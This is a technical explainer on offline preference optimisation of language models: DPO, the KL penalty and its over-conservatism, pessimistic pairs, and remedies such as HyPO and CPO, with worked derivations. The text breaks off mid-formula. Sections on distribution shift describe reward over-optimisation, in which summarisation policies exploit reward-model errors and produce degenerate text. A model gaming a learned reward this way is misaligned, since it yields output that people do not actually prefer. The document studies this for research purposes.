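# Over-conservatism in offline preference optimisation of language models, and the use of support constraints to relax it

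## Training a language model on a fixed set of preferences

Offline preference optimisation fine-tunes a language model on a fixed set of judgements, in each of which a person (or another model standing in for one) has picked the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers use it late in training, when the model already writes fluently, to shift it toward the responses that readers prefer. Nobody adds judgements during this training, so the model can learn about quality only from the existing set. Most methods therefore keep the model close to a frozen earlier copy, to protect against errors where the data are thin. This can also keep the model from producing rare responses that are better than the usual ones. Researchers call this problem over-conservatism, and some have tried to reduce it with looser constraints.

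### A language model as a policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 make a response of probability 0.02. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) uses this product to treat the model as a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation. The prompt x is the situation, the response y is the action, and π(y|x) is the probability of y given x. Since the probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, fine-tuning can make some responses more probable only by making others less probable.

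Preference training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. The resulting model imitates all its examples, including the poor ones. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) also observed in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this training does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym.

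Comparisons provide the missing information about quality. A labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as preferred, y_w, and the other as rejected, y_l (for "win" and "lose"). Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. But even comparisons are noisy. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries themselves, they agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

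A model of such choices therefore has to be probabilistic. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and the chance of a choice depends on the gap between two rewards:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response is preferred about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. The model also assumes that all responses can be ranked in a single order from worst to best. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce their choices.

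### Two routes from pairs to a policy

The older route goes through a reward model, which is a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers fit it to the pairs by making the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. Then they run reinforcement learning: the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The objective to maximise is

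average of r̂(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r̂ is the estimated reward, and the average runs over responses that the policy itself writes. The reference model π_ref is the frozen model against which training measures deviation, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours text that the reference model finds improbable. The coefficient β sets the price of that divergence. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for paying it. The term keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to what the reward model saw in its own training.

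The alternative is to train on the pairs directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the fact that the objective above has an exact solution to do away with the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, minimises this loss:

L_DPO = −E_D [ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

E_D is an average over the triples (x, y_w, y_l) in the dataset D. Each fraction divides the probability of a response under the policy by its probability under the reference model, so it is above 1 if training has made the response more probable. β times the logarithm of that fraction replaces the reward, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward. The function σ turns the difference between two implicit rewards into a predicted chance that the labeller chose y_w, as in Bradley–Terry. The negative logarithm makes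 the loss small when that chance is high.

Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model. Both fractions are then 1, the predicted chance is 50%, and the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.69. The updates then raise the probability of y_w relative to that of y_l, with the greatest weight on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order.

How far the policy must move depends heavily on β. If labellers choose y_w over y_l three times in four, the loss is lowest when σ equals 0.75. To reach that point, the odds of y_w against y_l must be 3 times their value under the reference model when β = 1, and 3^10 (about 59,000) times that value when β = 0.1.

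DPO does not sample from the policy during training, so it needs much less compute than reinforcement learning. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed that several methods use the same difference of log-ratios but apply a different loss function to it: logistic in DPO, squared error in IPO and hinge in SLiC. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model, but Tang and colleagues found that the regularisation from these losses generally differs from the KL penalty, because the losses compare the policy with the reference model only on responses in the dataset, whereas the penalty averages over responses sampled from the policy.

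### Where the pairs come from

Training is offline when the set of compared responses stays fixed, and online when labellers keep judging fresh responses from the policy as it changes. By this definition the reward-model route can be offline too. The policy writes new responses during reinforcement learning, but no person judges them. (Stiennon and colleagues call their own procedure offline although they alternated between batches of labelling and retraining, which on the definition used here is online training at a slow pace.)

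The choice between online and offline training matters for some tasks and hardly at all for others. When Ziegler and colleagues trained policies both ways to summarise Reddit posts, labellers preferred the online policy's summaries 71% of the time, and the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate. The two policies performed about equally well on the simpler tasks of continuing a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that these style tasks need very little data.

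The responses in a fixed dataset need not come from the reference model. The behaviour policy is the distribution that produced them, whether people or models wrote them. In the textbook version of DPO, the behaviour policy is the reference model, which writes both responses for people to label. However, developers often prefer to reuse a public dataset, and the model that wrote it may be unavailable. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend making a reference model by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which reduces the difference between the reference model and the behaviour policy but does not eliminate it. Stiennon and colleagues drew the summaries for comparison from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the human-written originals.

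The reference model can differ widely from the process that produced the preference data. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, trained a model to answer hotel reviews. Hotel managers had written the preferred replies. GPT-4 wrote the rejected ones, on instructions to get the tone wrong, for instance by offering more sympathy than explanation when the guest had complained about procedure. The reference model was an open model fine-tuned on the managers' replies, so it approximates the source of the preferred replies reasonably well but the source of the rejected ones poorly. Keeping a policy near such a reference model does not quite keep it near the data, although much of the literature treats the two as equivalent.

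### What goes wrong away from the data

The accuracy of a reward estimate is limited by the comparisons used to fit it. Training changes the responses the policy generates, so the estimate is applied to text unlike any that the labellers compared, a problem called distribution shift.

Stiennon and colleagues deliberately over-optimised summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, using progressively weaker KL penalties. Under light optimisation, labellers liked the summaries better. With further optimisation, their ratings fell short of the predicted ones, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. In samples from a policy at a KL divergence of 250, a post whose human-written summary said that a 28-year-old man would like to learn gymnastics became a complaint that he "stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics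 hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???". The policy summarised posts about a broken fridge and a colleague watching Netflix in nearly the same words, often ending with "pls halp". Probably few of the summaries that labellers had compared were like these, so the reward model had no basis for scoring them. It happened to score them high, and optimisation therefore pushed the policy towards producing them.

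Among many unfamiliar responses, some will have estimates that are too low and others estimates that are too high, and a procedure that looks for the highest estimate will systematically pick the ones that are too high. The same problem appeared earlier in offline reinforcement learning, the wider field of learning policies from logged data. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that a policy will learn to produce unfamiliar actions with wrongly inflated values if it can. In many of that field's methods the error also spreads because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the inflated value of one action enters the estimates for earlier steps. DPO scores a whole response at once, so errors do not spread this way, but its scores for unfamiliar responses can still be inflated.

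DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Win rates against divergence fitted the same form of curve that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) had established for methods that use a separate reward model, in which true quality rises at first and later declines.

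### The trade-off, and two words for its sides

Keeping a policy close to the data limits the damage from wrong estimates, but it also limits how much the policy can improve on mediocre data. These effects cannot be separated because, as *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, a policy must differ from the behaviour policy to be better than it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, put a size on the trade-off. In their simplified model the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s. M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence, and p the share of all responses that are candidates for a given prompt. The expected gain over the starting policy is then at most

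s · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the ceiling. If K is the smaller, the data would support more improvement than the constraint allows. If the data term is the smaller, extra divergence cannot raise the ceiling and risks over-optimisation, a rise in estimated reward while true quality stalls or falls. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow with the logarithm of M, which is slow: five hundred times as many comparisons justify about 6.2 more units of divergence. Even a million comparisons would justify fewer than 15, against the 250 of the gymnastics summary. (That comparison is rough, since gradient training also changes much that has no bearing on reward.)

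Their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, support the slow growth. A large reward model stood in for human labellers, and smaller ones learned from its choices. The best attainable true reward rose far more slowly than M or its square root. But the experiments used no human judgements, and they reweighted or selected sampled responses instead of training a policy. The compared responses also all came from the reference model, so the experiments did not test the hotel case, which has three different authors.

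A KL penalty does not improve the estimates either. In the reinforcement-learning experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the penalty did not measurably increase true reward at a given KL divergence. This suggests the penalty is useful for limiting how far training moves the model from its starting point.

"Safety" without qualification here means protection from harm or loss caused by acting on wrong reward estimates. Offline reinforcement learning uses the word in roughly this sense, and *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes the danger as policies that exploit value that does not exist. Most writing on language models uses "safety" to mean the absence of harmful content, such as abuse or instructions for making weapons. A policy identical to its reference model is perfectly safe in the first sense,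 but it will write abuse exactly as often as the reference model does.

Over-conservatism is the loss of achievable reward when a constraint keeps the policy close to mediocre data despite evidence that moving away would be better. Rafailov and colleagues mention a coding assistant whose training data contain many common mistakes and a little excellent code. Keeping the assistant close to typical behaviour would preserve the mistakes. Wang and Ge argue more generally that the KL constraint ties a policy to suboptimal offline data. They propose replacing it with a support constraint, which rules out only responses that the source of the data would almost never give.

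It is prudent to avoid a response when the data provide little evidence about it, however good it might turn out to be. In Wang and Ge's pairs, the manager's reply always wins. The pairs are good evidence for moving the model toward replies like the managers', but none of them shows a reply that beats a manager's, so a policy that tries to do better than the managers relies on extrapolation.

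## How the KL penalty ties the policy to the reference model

The objective from the previous section is the policy's average estimated reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. Exactly one policy maximises it, and a short formula for that policy shows how much a high reward can raise the probability of a response that the reference model seldom produces.

In a simple example, a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model gives A with probability 0.70, B with 0.28 and C with 0.02, and their estimated rewards are 0, 1 and 2. C has the highest estimated reward but is the least likely response, and the reference model's average estimated reward is 0.28 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.32.

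### The policy that maximises the objective

For a single prompt, leaving x out of the notation, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where both sums run over all responses. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] ).

This would be −β times a KL divergence if the quantities in square brackets summed to one. They generally don't, so call their sum Z and divide each of them by it:

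π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Now π* is a proper probability distribution, and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So π* is the unique maximiser and scores β log Z. Rafailov and colleagues give this proof. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes that, by the last equation, any other policy falls short of this score by β times its divergence from π*. (That paper writes β for what is 1/β here.) The proof assumes that training can set the probability of each response freely. Training a neural network can't quite do this, because the probabilities of all responses depend on the same parameters.

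With β = 1, A's weight stays at 0.70, B's becomes 0.28 × e ≈ 0.761 and C's becomes 0.02 × e² ≈ 0.148. Dividing by their sum, Z ≈ 1.609, gives probabilities of about 0.435, 0.473 and 0.092. Average reward rises from 0.32 to 0.66. B is now more likely than A, but C, the best response, still appears less than 10% of the time.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, which shows why the optimum is where it is. At π*, the reward of a response minus β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every response. If one response had a higher net value than another, moving a little probability to it from the other would improve the objective. In this example, the shared value is 0.476. C has a reward of 2, and the penalty subtracts 1.524 because C has become 4.6 times as frequent. A has a reward of 0, and the same term adds 0.476 because A has become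 rarer.

The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces it from the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics through control theory in the 2000s, and remarks that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

### From the formula to DPO

Developers cannot simply compute π* for a language model, since Z is a sum over every possible text. Reinforcement learning approaches π* by trial and error. DPO instead solves the formula for the reward:

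r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The unknown Z(x) remains, but it depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain β log Z(x), so it cancels, leaving only the difference between the two implicit rewards. DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained and fits that difference to the labellers' choices, which gives the loss in the previous section. In the example with β = 1, the implicit rewards of B and A are 0.524 and −0.476. Neither equals the response's estimated reward, but their difference is exactly 1, the same as the difference between the estimated rewards.

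β log Z(x) cannot be determined from comparisons, but Rafailov and colleagues proved that this does not matter, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves π* unchanged. They also showed that, if the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, any reward function can be written as an implicit reward plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. Tang and colleagues extended the equivalence to other losses without the Bradley–Terry assumption. They proved that the policy with the lowest possible loss is also the KL-optimal policy for some reward function that minimises the matching reward-model loss. Both results concern the exact minimum of the loss, and training on a finite set of pairs does not necessarily enforce the KL penalty used in the derivation.

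DPO has a close relative in advantage-weighted regression, a 2019 method from offline reinforcement learning that Rafailov and colleagues cite as a forerunner. That method trains a policy to imitate logged actions, and gives more weight to actions that turned out better than expected. The excess over the expected value is the advantage. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes the connection explicit by treating β log Z as the expected value V. The optimum is then

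π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( (r(y) − V) / β ),

with no separate Z. In the example V is 0.476, and the weights on A, B and C are about 0.62, 1.69 and 4.59. Suppose a log holds 100 responses sampled from the reference model. If two of them are C, they count as about nine. But about 13% of such logs would contain no C at all, and no weighting of those logs could teach the policy to produce it. DPO also uses the rejected responses, which weighted imitation of good examples does not.

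### How far the policy can move

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so a response with zero reference probability stays at zero whatever its reward. If rewards are bounded, the factor is never zero, so non-zero probabilities stay non-zero. *DreOPD* (2026), a paper on a different class of generative models, proves that the optimum and the reference model have the same support, meaning the set of outputs with non-zero probability. Language models give almost any string some probability, so exact zeros seldom matter in practice, but Zhao points out that the probability of a whole response can still be extremely small.

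For those responses, the logarithm of the multiplier π*/π_ref is r(y)/β − log Z. Z is an average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, so log Z lies between the smallest and largest values of r/β. The logarithm of the multiplier therefore cannot exceed the range of the reward divided by β. In the example the range is 2, so at β = 1 no response can become more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, which caps the probability of C at 0.148.

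If one response is N times rarer than another under the reference model, it needs a reward advantage of β log N to become equally probable. C is 14 times rarer than B, so it needs an advantage of 2.64β. Its actual advantage is 1, so it overtakes B only when β is below about 0.38. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for a response a million times rarer than another to become equally probable, labellers would have to prefer it by a million to one when β = 1, and by about four to one when β = 0.1.

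There is also a ceiling on the average reward of any policy, whatever method produced it. It applies when the rewards of the reference model's responses are sub-Gaussian with parameter s, which roughly means that extreme rewards are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation s. Formally, log E_ref[ exp( t(r − r̄) ) ] ≤ t²s²/2 for every number t, where r̄ is the reference model's average reward. The maximum value derived above, with 1/t in the place of β, then gives for any policy and any positive t

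gain ≤ KL/t + t s²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/s, which leaves

gain ≤ s · √(2·KL).

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved this bound for language-model training and stressed that no algorithm can beat it. A larger gain would require a reference model that produces extreme rewards more often. Because the bound grows with the square root of the divergence, a policy already at the bound needs at least four times the divergence to double its gain. The bound of Aouad and colleagues in the previous section has the same form. Rewards confined to an interval of length 2 are sub-Gaussian with s = 1, so in the example the optimum's divergence of 0.181 allows a gain of at most 0.60, compared with an actual gain of 0.34.

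Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, found the exact gain of the optimal policy:

gain = β · [ KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*) ].

The two divergences in the example are 0.181 and 0.156, which sum to 0.337. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the square-root ceiling as unachievable, which seems too strong, because the optimal policy would reach it at every β if the reference model's rewards followed a bell curve exactly. But their version has the practical advantage that developers can estimate it from samples of the reference model before training.

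Monteiro Paes and colleagues used such estimates to check how close real training comes to the optimum on two tasks, avoiding harmful content and summarising Reddit posts. Two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, achieved substantially less reward than was possible at the same divergence. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score, came close to the optimum. Poor optimisation, as well as a tight penalty, may therefore explain why a policy has improved too little.

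### Turning β down

As β grows very large, π* approaches the reference model. As β approaches zero, π* concentrates on the response with the highest estimated reward among those the reference model can produce. The example moves quickly between these extremes:

| Policy | A | B | C | Average estimated reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.700 | 0.280 | 0.020 | 0.32 | 0 |
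| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.435 | 0.473 | 0.092 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.181 | 0.536 | 0.283 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Optimum, β = 0.25 | 0.009 | 0.202 | 0.789 | 1.78 | 2.79 |

If the estimates are right, a small β is better. But suppose the reward model has overrated C, whose true reward is 0. Average true reward is then 0.28 under the reference model, 0.47 at β = 1 and 0.54 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.25 it drops to 0.20, which is worse than no training, even though the estimated reward is higher than at the larger values of β. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the gap between training on an estimated reward and training on the true one grows with the error in the estimate and with 1/β.

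### Two parts of the penalty

For any distribution p, the KL divergence splits into two terms:

−KL(π ‖ p) = E_π[ log p(y) ] + H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y).

The first term is the average log-probability under p of the policy's responses. Maximising it alone would produce a policy that always gives the single most probable response under p. The second term, H(π), is the entropy of the policy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. Entropy is zero for a policy that always gives the same response and greatest for one that gives all responses equally often, so this term counters the first by favouring a wider spread. The sum of the two terms is highest, at zero, when π = p.

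Let p be the reference model. Before training, the average log-probability of the policy's responses under p is −0.684, and the policy's entropy is 0.684. At the optimum for β = 1, these terms are −1.117 and 0.935. The new policy's responses are less typical of the reference model, which lowers the first term by 0.432, but more varied, which raises the second by 0.251. The KL divergence is the difference between these two changes, 0.181.

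Removing either the entropy term or the log-probability term changes the optimum substantially. Without entropy, the objective is the average of r(y) + β log p(y), so the best policy always gives the response with the highest value of that sum. At β = 1 that response is B, which scores −0.27, compared with −0.36 for A and −1.91 for C. Without the log-probability term, the optimum is proportional to exp(r(y)/β), as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives for training with an entropy bonus alone. C would then appear 67% of the time, because its rarity under the reference model would no longer lower its probability.

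### What is conservative about the penalty

A policy that always answers B would raise the average reward from 0.32 to 1. The reference model already gives B in 28% of its responses, but the policy's KL divergence from it is still log(1/0.28) ≈ 1.27. At β = 1, the policy's objective value is therefore 1 − 1.27 = −0.27, which is lower than the reference model's 0.32. Even a policy that always answers A, the most common response, has a divergence of 0.36.

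The policy incurs all of this penalty without leaving the data. The KL penalty applies to changes in the relative frequency of familiar responses as well as to moves toward unfamiliar ones, and it uses the same logarithmic scale for both. Unfamiliar text does incur a larger penalty: always giving a response with a reference probability of one in a million would incur a penalty of 13.8. But the penalty does not depend on the number of comparisons. Moving from A to B would incur the same penalty whether labellers had compared them ten times or had settled the question beyond doubt with a million comparisons.

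The example supports a milder version of Wang and Ge's criticism of the KL constraint. At a given β, the optimal policy does improve on the reference model, but by much less than the estimated rewards would justify if they were reliable. Some of that restraint may be desirable, because a policy that always gives the same answer is less useful when people want variety, and a reward that scores each response separately cannot measure the loss of variety.

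A stronger defence is that the reference model contains information that the comparisons do not. Dymetman mentions a Bayesian reading of the formula, which Korbak and colleagues proposed in 2022. In this reading, π_ref is a prior belief about what a good response looks like, and exp(r/β) is the evidence that updates it. The prior reflects what the model learned about grammar, relevance and acceptable replies from far more text than any preference dataset contains. If we added to the three responses a million garbled strings, each with an estimated reward of −5, training at β = 1 with only an entropy bonus would give the garbled strings 99.8% of the probability because there are so many of them. The KL penalty would keep them as rare as they are under the reference model, or make them rarer.

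Developers can also lower β when the penalty is too tight. But β is one number for every response, so lowering it to allow more of B and C also allows more text that nobody has evaluated. Reward models usually end in a linear layer, as Mroueh notes, so their scores for such text have no upper limit. Suppose a fourth response has a reference probability of one in a million and a mistaken reward of 8. The optimal policy produces it 0.2% of the time at β = 1 and about 70% of the time at β = 0.5.

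## When the reference model prefers the worse response

In the three-response example, C's reward is 2 higher than A's, so labellers would choose C over A about 88% of the time. But the reference model gives A 35 times as often as C, and at β = 1 the KL penalty is strong enough that the optimal policy still gives A 4.7 times as often.

A similar conflict arises in the DPO loss whenever the reference model finds the rejected response more probable. Define the policy's margin on a pair as

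Δ_θ = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x),

and let Δ_ref be the same quantity for the reference model. The policy ranks the pair correctly when Δ_θ is positive. In this notation the DPO loss on one pair is

−log σ( β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) ),

so it depends only on how far the policy's margin exceeds the reference model's. If Δ_ref is very negative, the policy can reach a low loss while still giving the rejected response the higher probability.

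### How the learning signal fades

Each update increases Δ_θ with a strength proportional to β times a weight, σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)). The weight is 0.5 on every pair at the start of training and shrinks as the policy's margin rises above the reference model's. To correct a wrong ranking, Δ_θ must rise from Δ_ref to zero, and by then the weight has fallen to σ(βΔ_ref).

These margins are differences in natural log-probability, so their unit is the nat. A gap of 10 nats means the reference model gives the rejected response about 22,000 (e^10) times the probability of the preferred one.

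| Reference model's gap in favour of the rejected response | Loss at the flip, β = 0.1 | Weight at the flip, β = 0.1 | Weight at the flip, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 nats | 0.313 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 25 nats | 0.079 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 50 nats | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.38 |

With β = 0.1 and a gap of 10 nats, the weight at the flip is σ(−1) ≈ 0.27, about half its initial value. With a gap of 50 nats, it is σ(−5) ≈ 0.007, and learning on that pair has nearly stopped. If each update moved the margin in proportion to the weight, and nothing else affected it, closing the wider gap would take about 56 times as many updates, although it is only five times as wide. In real training, updates for other pairs also change the same parameters, and common optimisers rescale the gradient, so a pair's weight matters mostly relative to the weights of other pairs.

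Gaps of 50 nats are common between whole responses because every token adds to the sum. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed Δ_ref for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, and found a standard deviation of about 47 nats across a public preference dataset.

### How often training corrects the ranking

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) were early to measure the problem, in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They defined ranking accuracy as the share of pairs on which a model gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one. They tested open models that had already had preference training, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, on samples of 1,000 examples from common datasets, and most scored below 60%.

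To find out how much of this shortfall the objective itself would cause, they calculated the ranking accuracy of a perfectly trained policy. If a share α of raters prefers y_w, the optimum satisfies

π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x) = [ π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] · ( α / (1 − α) )^(1/β).

For Zephyr, on a validation set that records how the raters split, the formula gave a median accuracy of 99% over a range of β, while the model's actual accuracy was 42%. The 99% is probably too high. Where the raters were unanimous, α is 1 and the formula gives infinite odds, so Chen and colleagues substituted a value just below 1. That value assumes that nearly everyone would agree, which agreement among a few raters does not show.

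They also tracked how the rankings of 1,000 training pairs changed as they trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO, three times each, on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. In the Pythia run, the loss fell steadily, but the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses grew mostly on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, which is where a developer would normally stop training, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had become correctly ranked. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

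Chen and colleagues proved that the policy ranks a pair correctly exactly when the loss on that pair is at or below −log σ(−βΔ_ref). This formula gives the loss column in the table above. A loss of 0.2 is low enough to correct a 10-nat gap but far too high for a 50-nat gap, so a falling average loss gives little indication of how many rankings are right.

The reference model's margin may not be the only obstacle. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, trained DPO policies and separate reward models from the same checkpoints on the same comparisons, labelled by a larger reward model. The separate reward models judged newly generated responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. The implicit reward subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, so the reference model's ranking cannot by itself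 explain this result. Preferences may be harder to learn when a model has to express them through the probabilities of whole texts.

### Ignoring the reference model when it disagrees

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls a pair pessimistic when Δ_ref is negative, and calls the early fading of the gradient premature satisfaction. The paper reports Δ_ref for the training pairs of UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 61,000 comparisons, using three versions of Llama-3-8B as the reference model. Stronger reference models gave fewer pessimistic pairs, but even with the best of the three, which had already been through preference training, about 45% of the pairs were pessimistic.

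Their method, HyPO (short for hybrid DPO), changes one term in the loss:

−log σ( β(Δ_θ − max{0, Δ_ref}) ).

When the reference model ranks the pair correctly, HyPO is the same as ordinary DPO. When it doesn't, HyPO treats the reference model as neutral, so the pair's weight is 0.5 at the point where the policy's ranking flips, however wide the reference model's gap was. In the idealised calculation above, HyPO closes the 50-nat gap with about one twenty-fifth of the updates that DPO needs.

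Yuan and colleagues trained models with DPO and HyPO from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B checkpoint, using identical data and settings. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs was 55.9% for DPO and 60.4% for HyPO. They also tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with reference answers. Its length-controlled win rate, which corrects for GPT-4's bias towards long answers, was 24.3% for DPO, 26.1% for DPO with an added term for imitating the preferred responses, and 28.8% for HyPO.

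However, this run used β = 0.01. At that setting, DPO's weight at the flip is still 0.38 for a 50-nat gap, so the gradient had hardly shrunk. The improvement is good evidence for the clipped loss but weak evidence that vanishing gradients limited DPO. HyPO also gives pessimistic pairs more weight than DPO does from the first update, which alone may explain the difference.

Yuan and colleagues' headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a version of the method with two additions. It uses a reference model that has already had preference training, and it requires the policy to beat the reference margin by a further 10 nats. When they removed both additions from the Llama-3 runs, about half of the improvement over DPO remained.

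Clipping removes some protection against bad labels. A reference model may favour the rejected response because the labeller made a mistake. DPO's gradient then shrinks during training, which limits the damage, whereas HyPO continues to train the model toward the wrong response. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this. The problem could matter often, because labellers frequently disagree.

### Does DPO still optimise the KL-penalised objective?

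Yang and colleagues argue that pessimistic pairs undermine the theory behind DPO. The KL-optimal policy's margin on a pair is Δ_ref plus the reward difference divided by β, so it ranks the pair correctly only if

Δ_ref > −( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) / β.

They claim that DPO is equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a reward model if and only if this condition holds for every pair in the dataset. Where it fails, they argue, RLHF by design settles on a policy that prefers the rejected response. DPO keeps pushing Δ_θ up, but its gradient weakens, and the policy can get stuck with a margin between Δ_ref and zero, where the loss is low but the ranking is still wrong.

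C and A are an example. Their reference margin is log(0.02/0.70) ≈ −3.56 and their reward difference is 2, so at β = 1 the condition would require −3.56 to exceed −2. The condition fails for any β above about 0.56, and the KL-optimal policy then prefers A. The KL-optimal policy therefore does not always agree with the majority of labellers.

This case is still consistent with the equivalence. If the dataset contains many comparisons of C with A and C wins 88% of them, the average DPO loss is lowest at Δ_θ = −3.56 + 2 = −1.56. This is also the KL-optimal margin, so DPO and KL-regularised optimisation agree on a policy that prefers A. They differ if the dataset contains a single comparison, won by C, because the DPO loss then keeps falling however large Δ_θ becomes. The same happens with a single comparison of B and A, even though that pair satisfies the condition at β = 1. One recorded win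 for B would push DPO beyond the KL-optimal margin of 0.08.

DPO and RLHF stop being equivalent in these cases because each pair has only one label, as in most datasets, not because the reference model is pessimistic. Yang and colleagues' proof that the two methods diverge when the condition fails considers a pair with one recorded winner, and the drop in loss they derive would occur even if the condition held. They also acknowledge in their appendices that the substitution that produces the DPO loss is valid for either sign of the margin, and that RLHF also prefers the rejected response when the condition fails.

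The condition is still useful because it identifies the pairs that would stay wrongly ranked even if the KL-penalised objective were optimised perfectly. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated it for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. This seems hard to reconcile with the 99% accuracy that Chen and colleagues calculated for a perfectly trained policy.

The two calculations assume very different strengths of preference. In Yang and colleagues' data, the reward difference divided by β averaged 0.20, which implies an average reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers would choose the better response only 50.5% of the time at that difference. If they chose it 75% of the time, the right-hand side of the condition would be −11 instead of −0.2. Assuming that the margins are normally distributed, about 37% of pairs would then violate the condition, compared with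 about 14% if labellers chose the better response 99% of the time. How much of the misranking is due to the objective therefore depends on how strong people's preferences are, which a dataset with one label per pair does not record.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is constrained preference optimisation, or CPO. It adds γ times the policy's average margin on the dataset to the KL-penalised objective, so a policy that ranks pairs correctly scores higher. After an approximation, the loss becomes

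−log σ( β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) − γ [ 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x) ] ).
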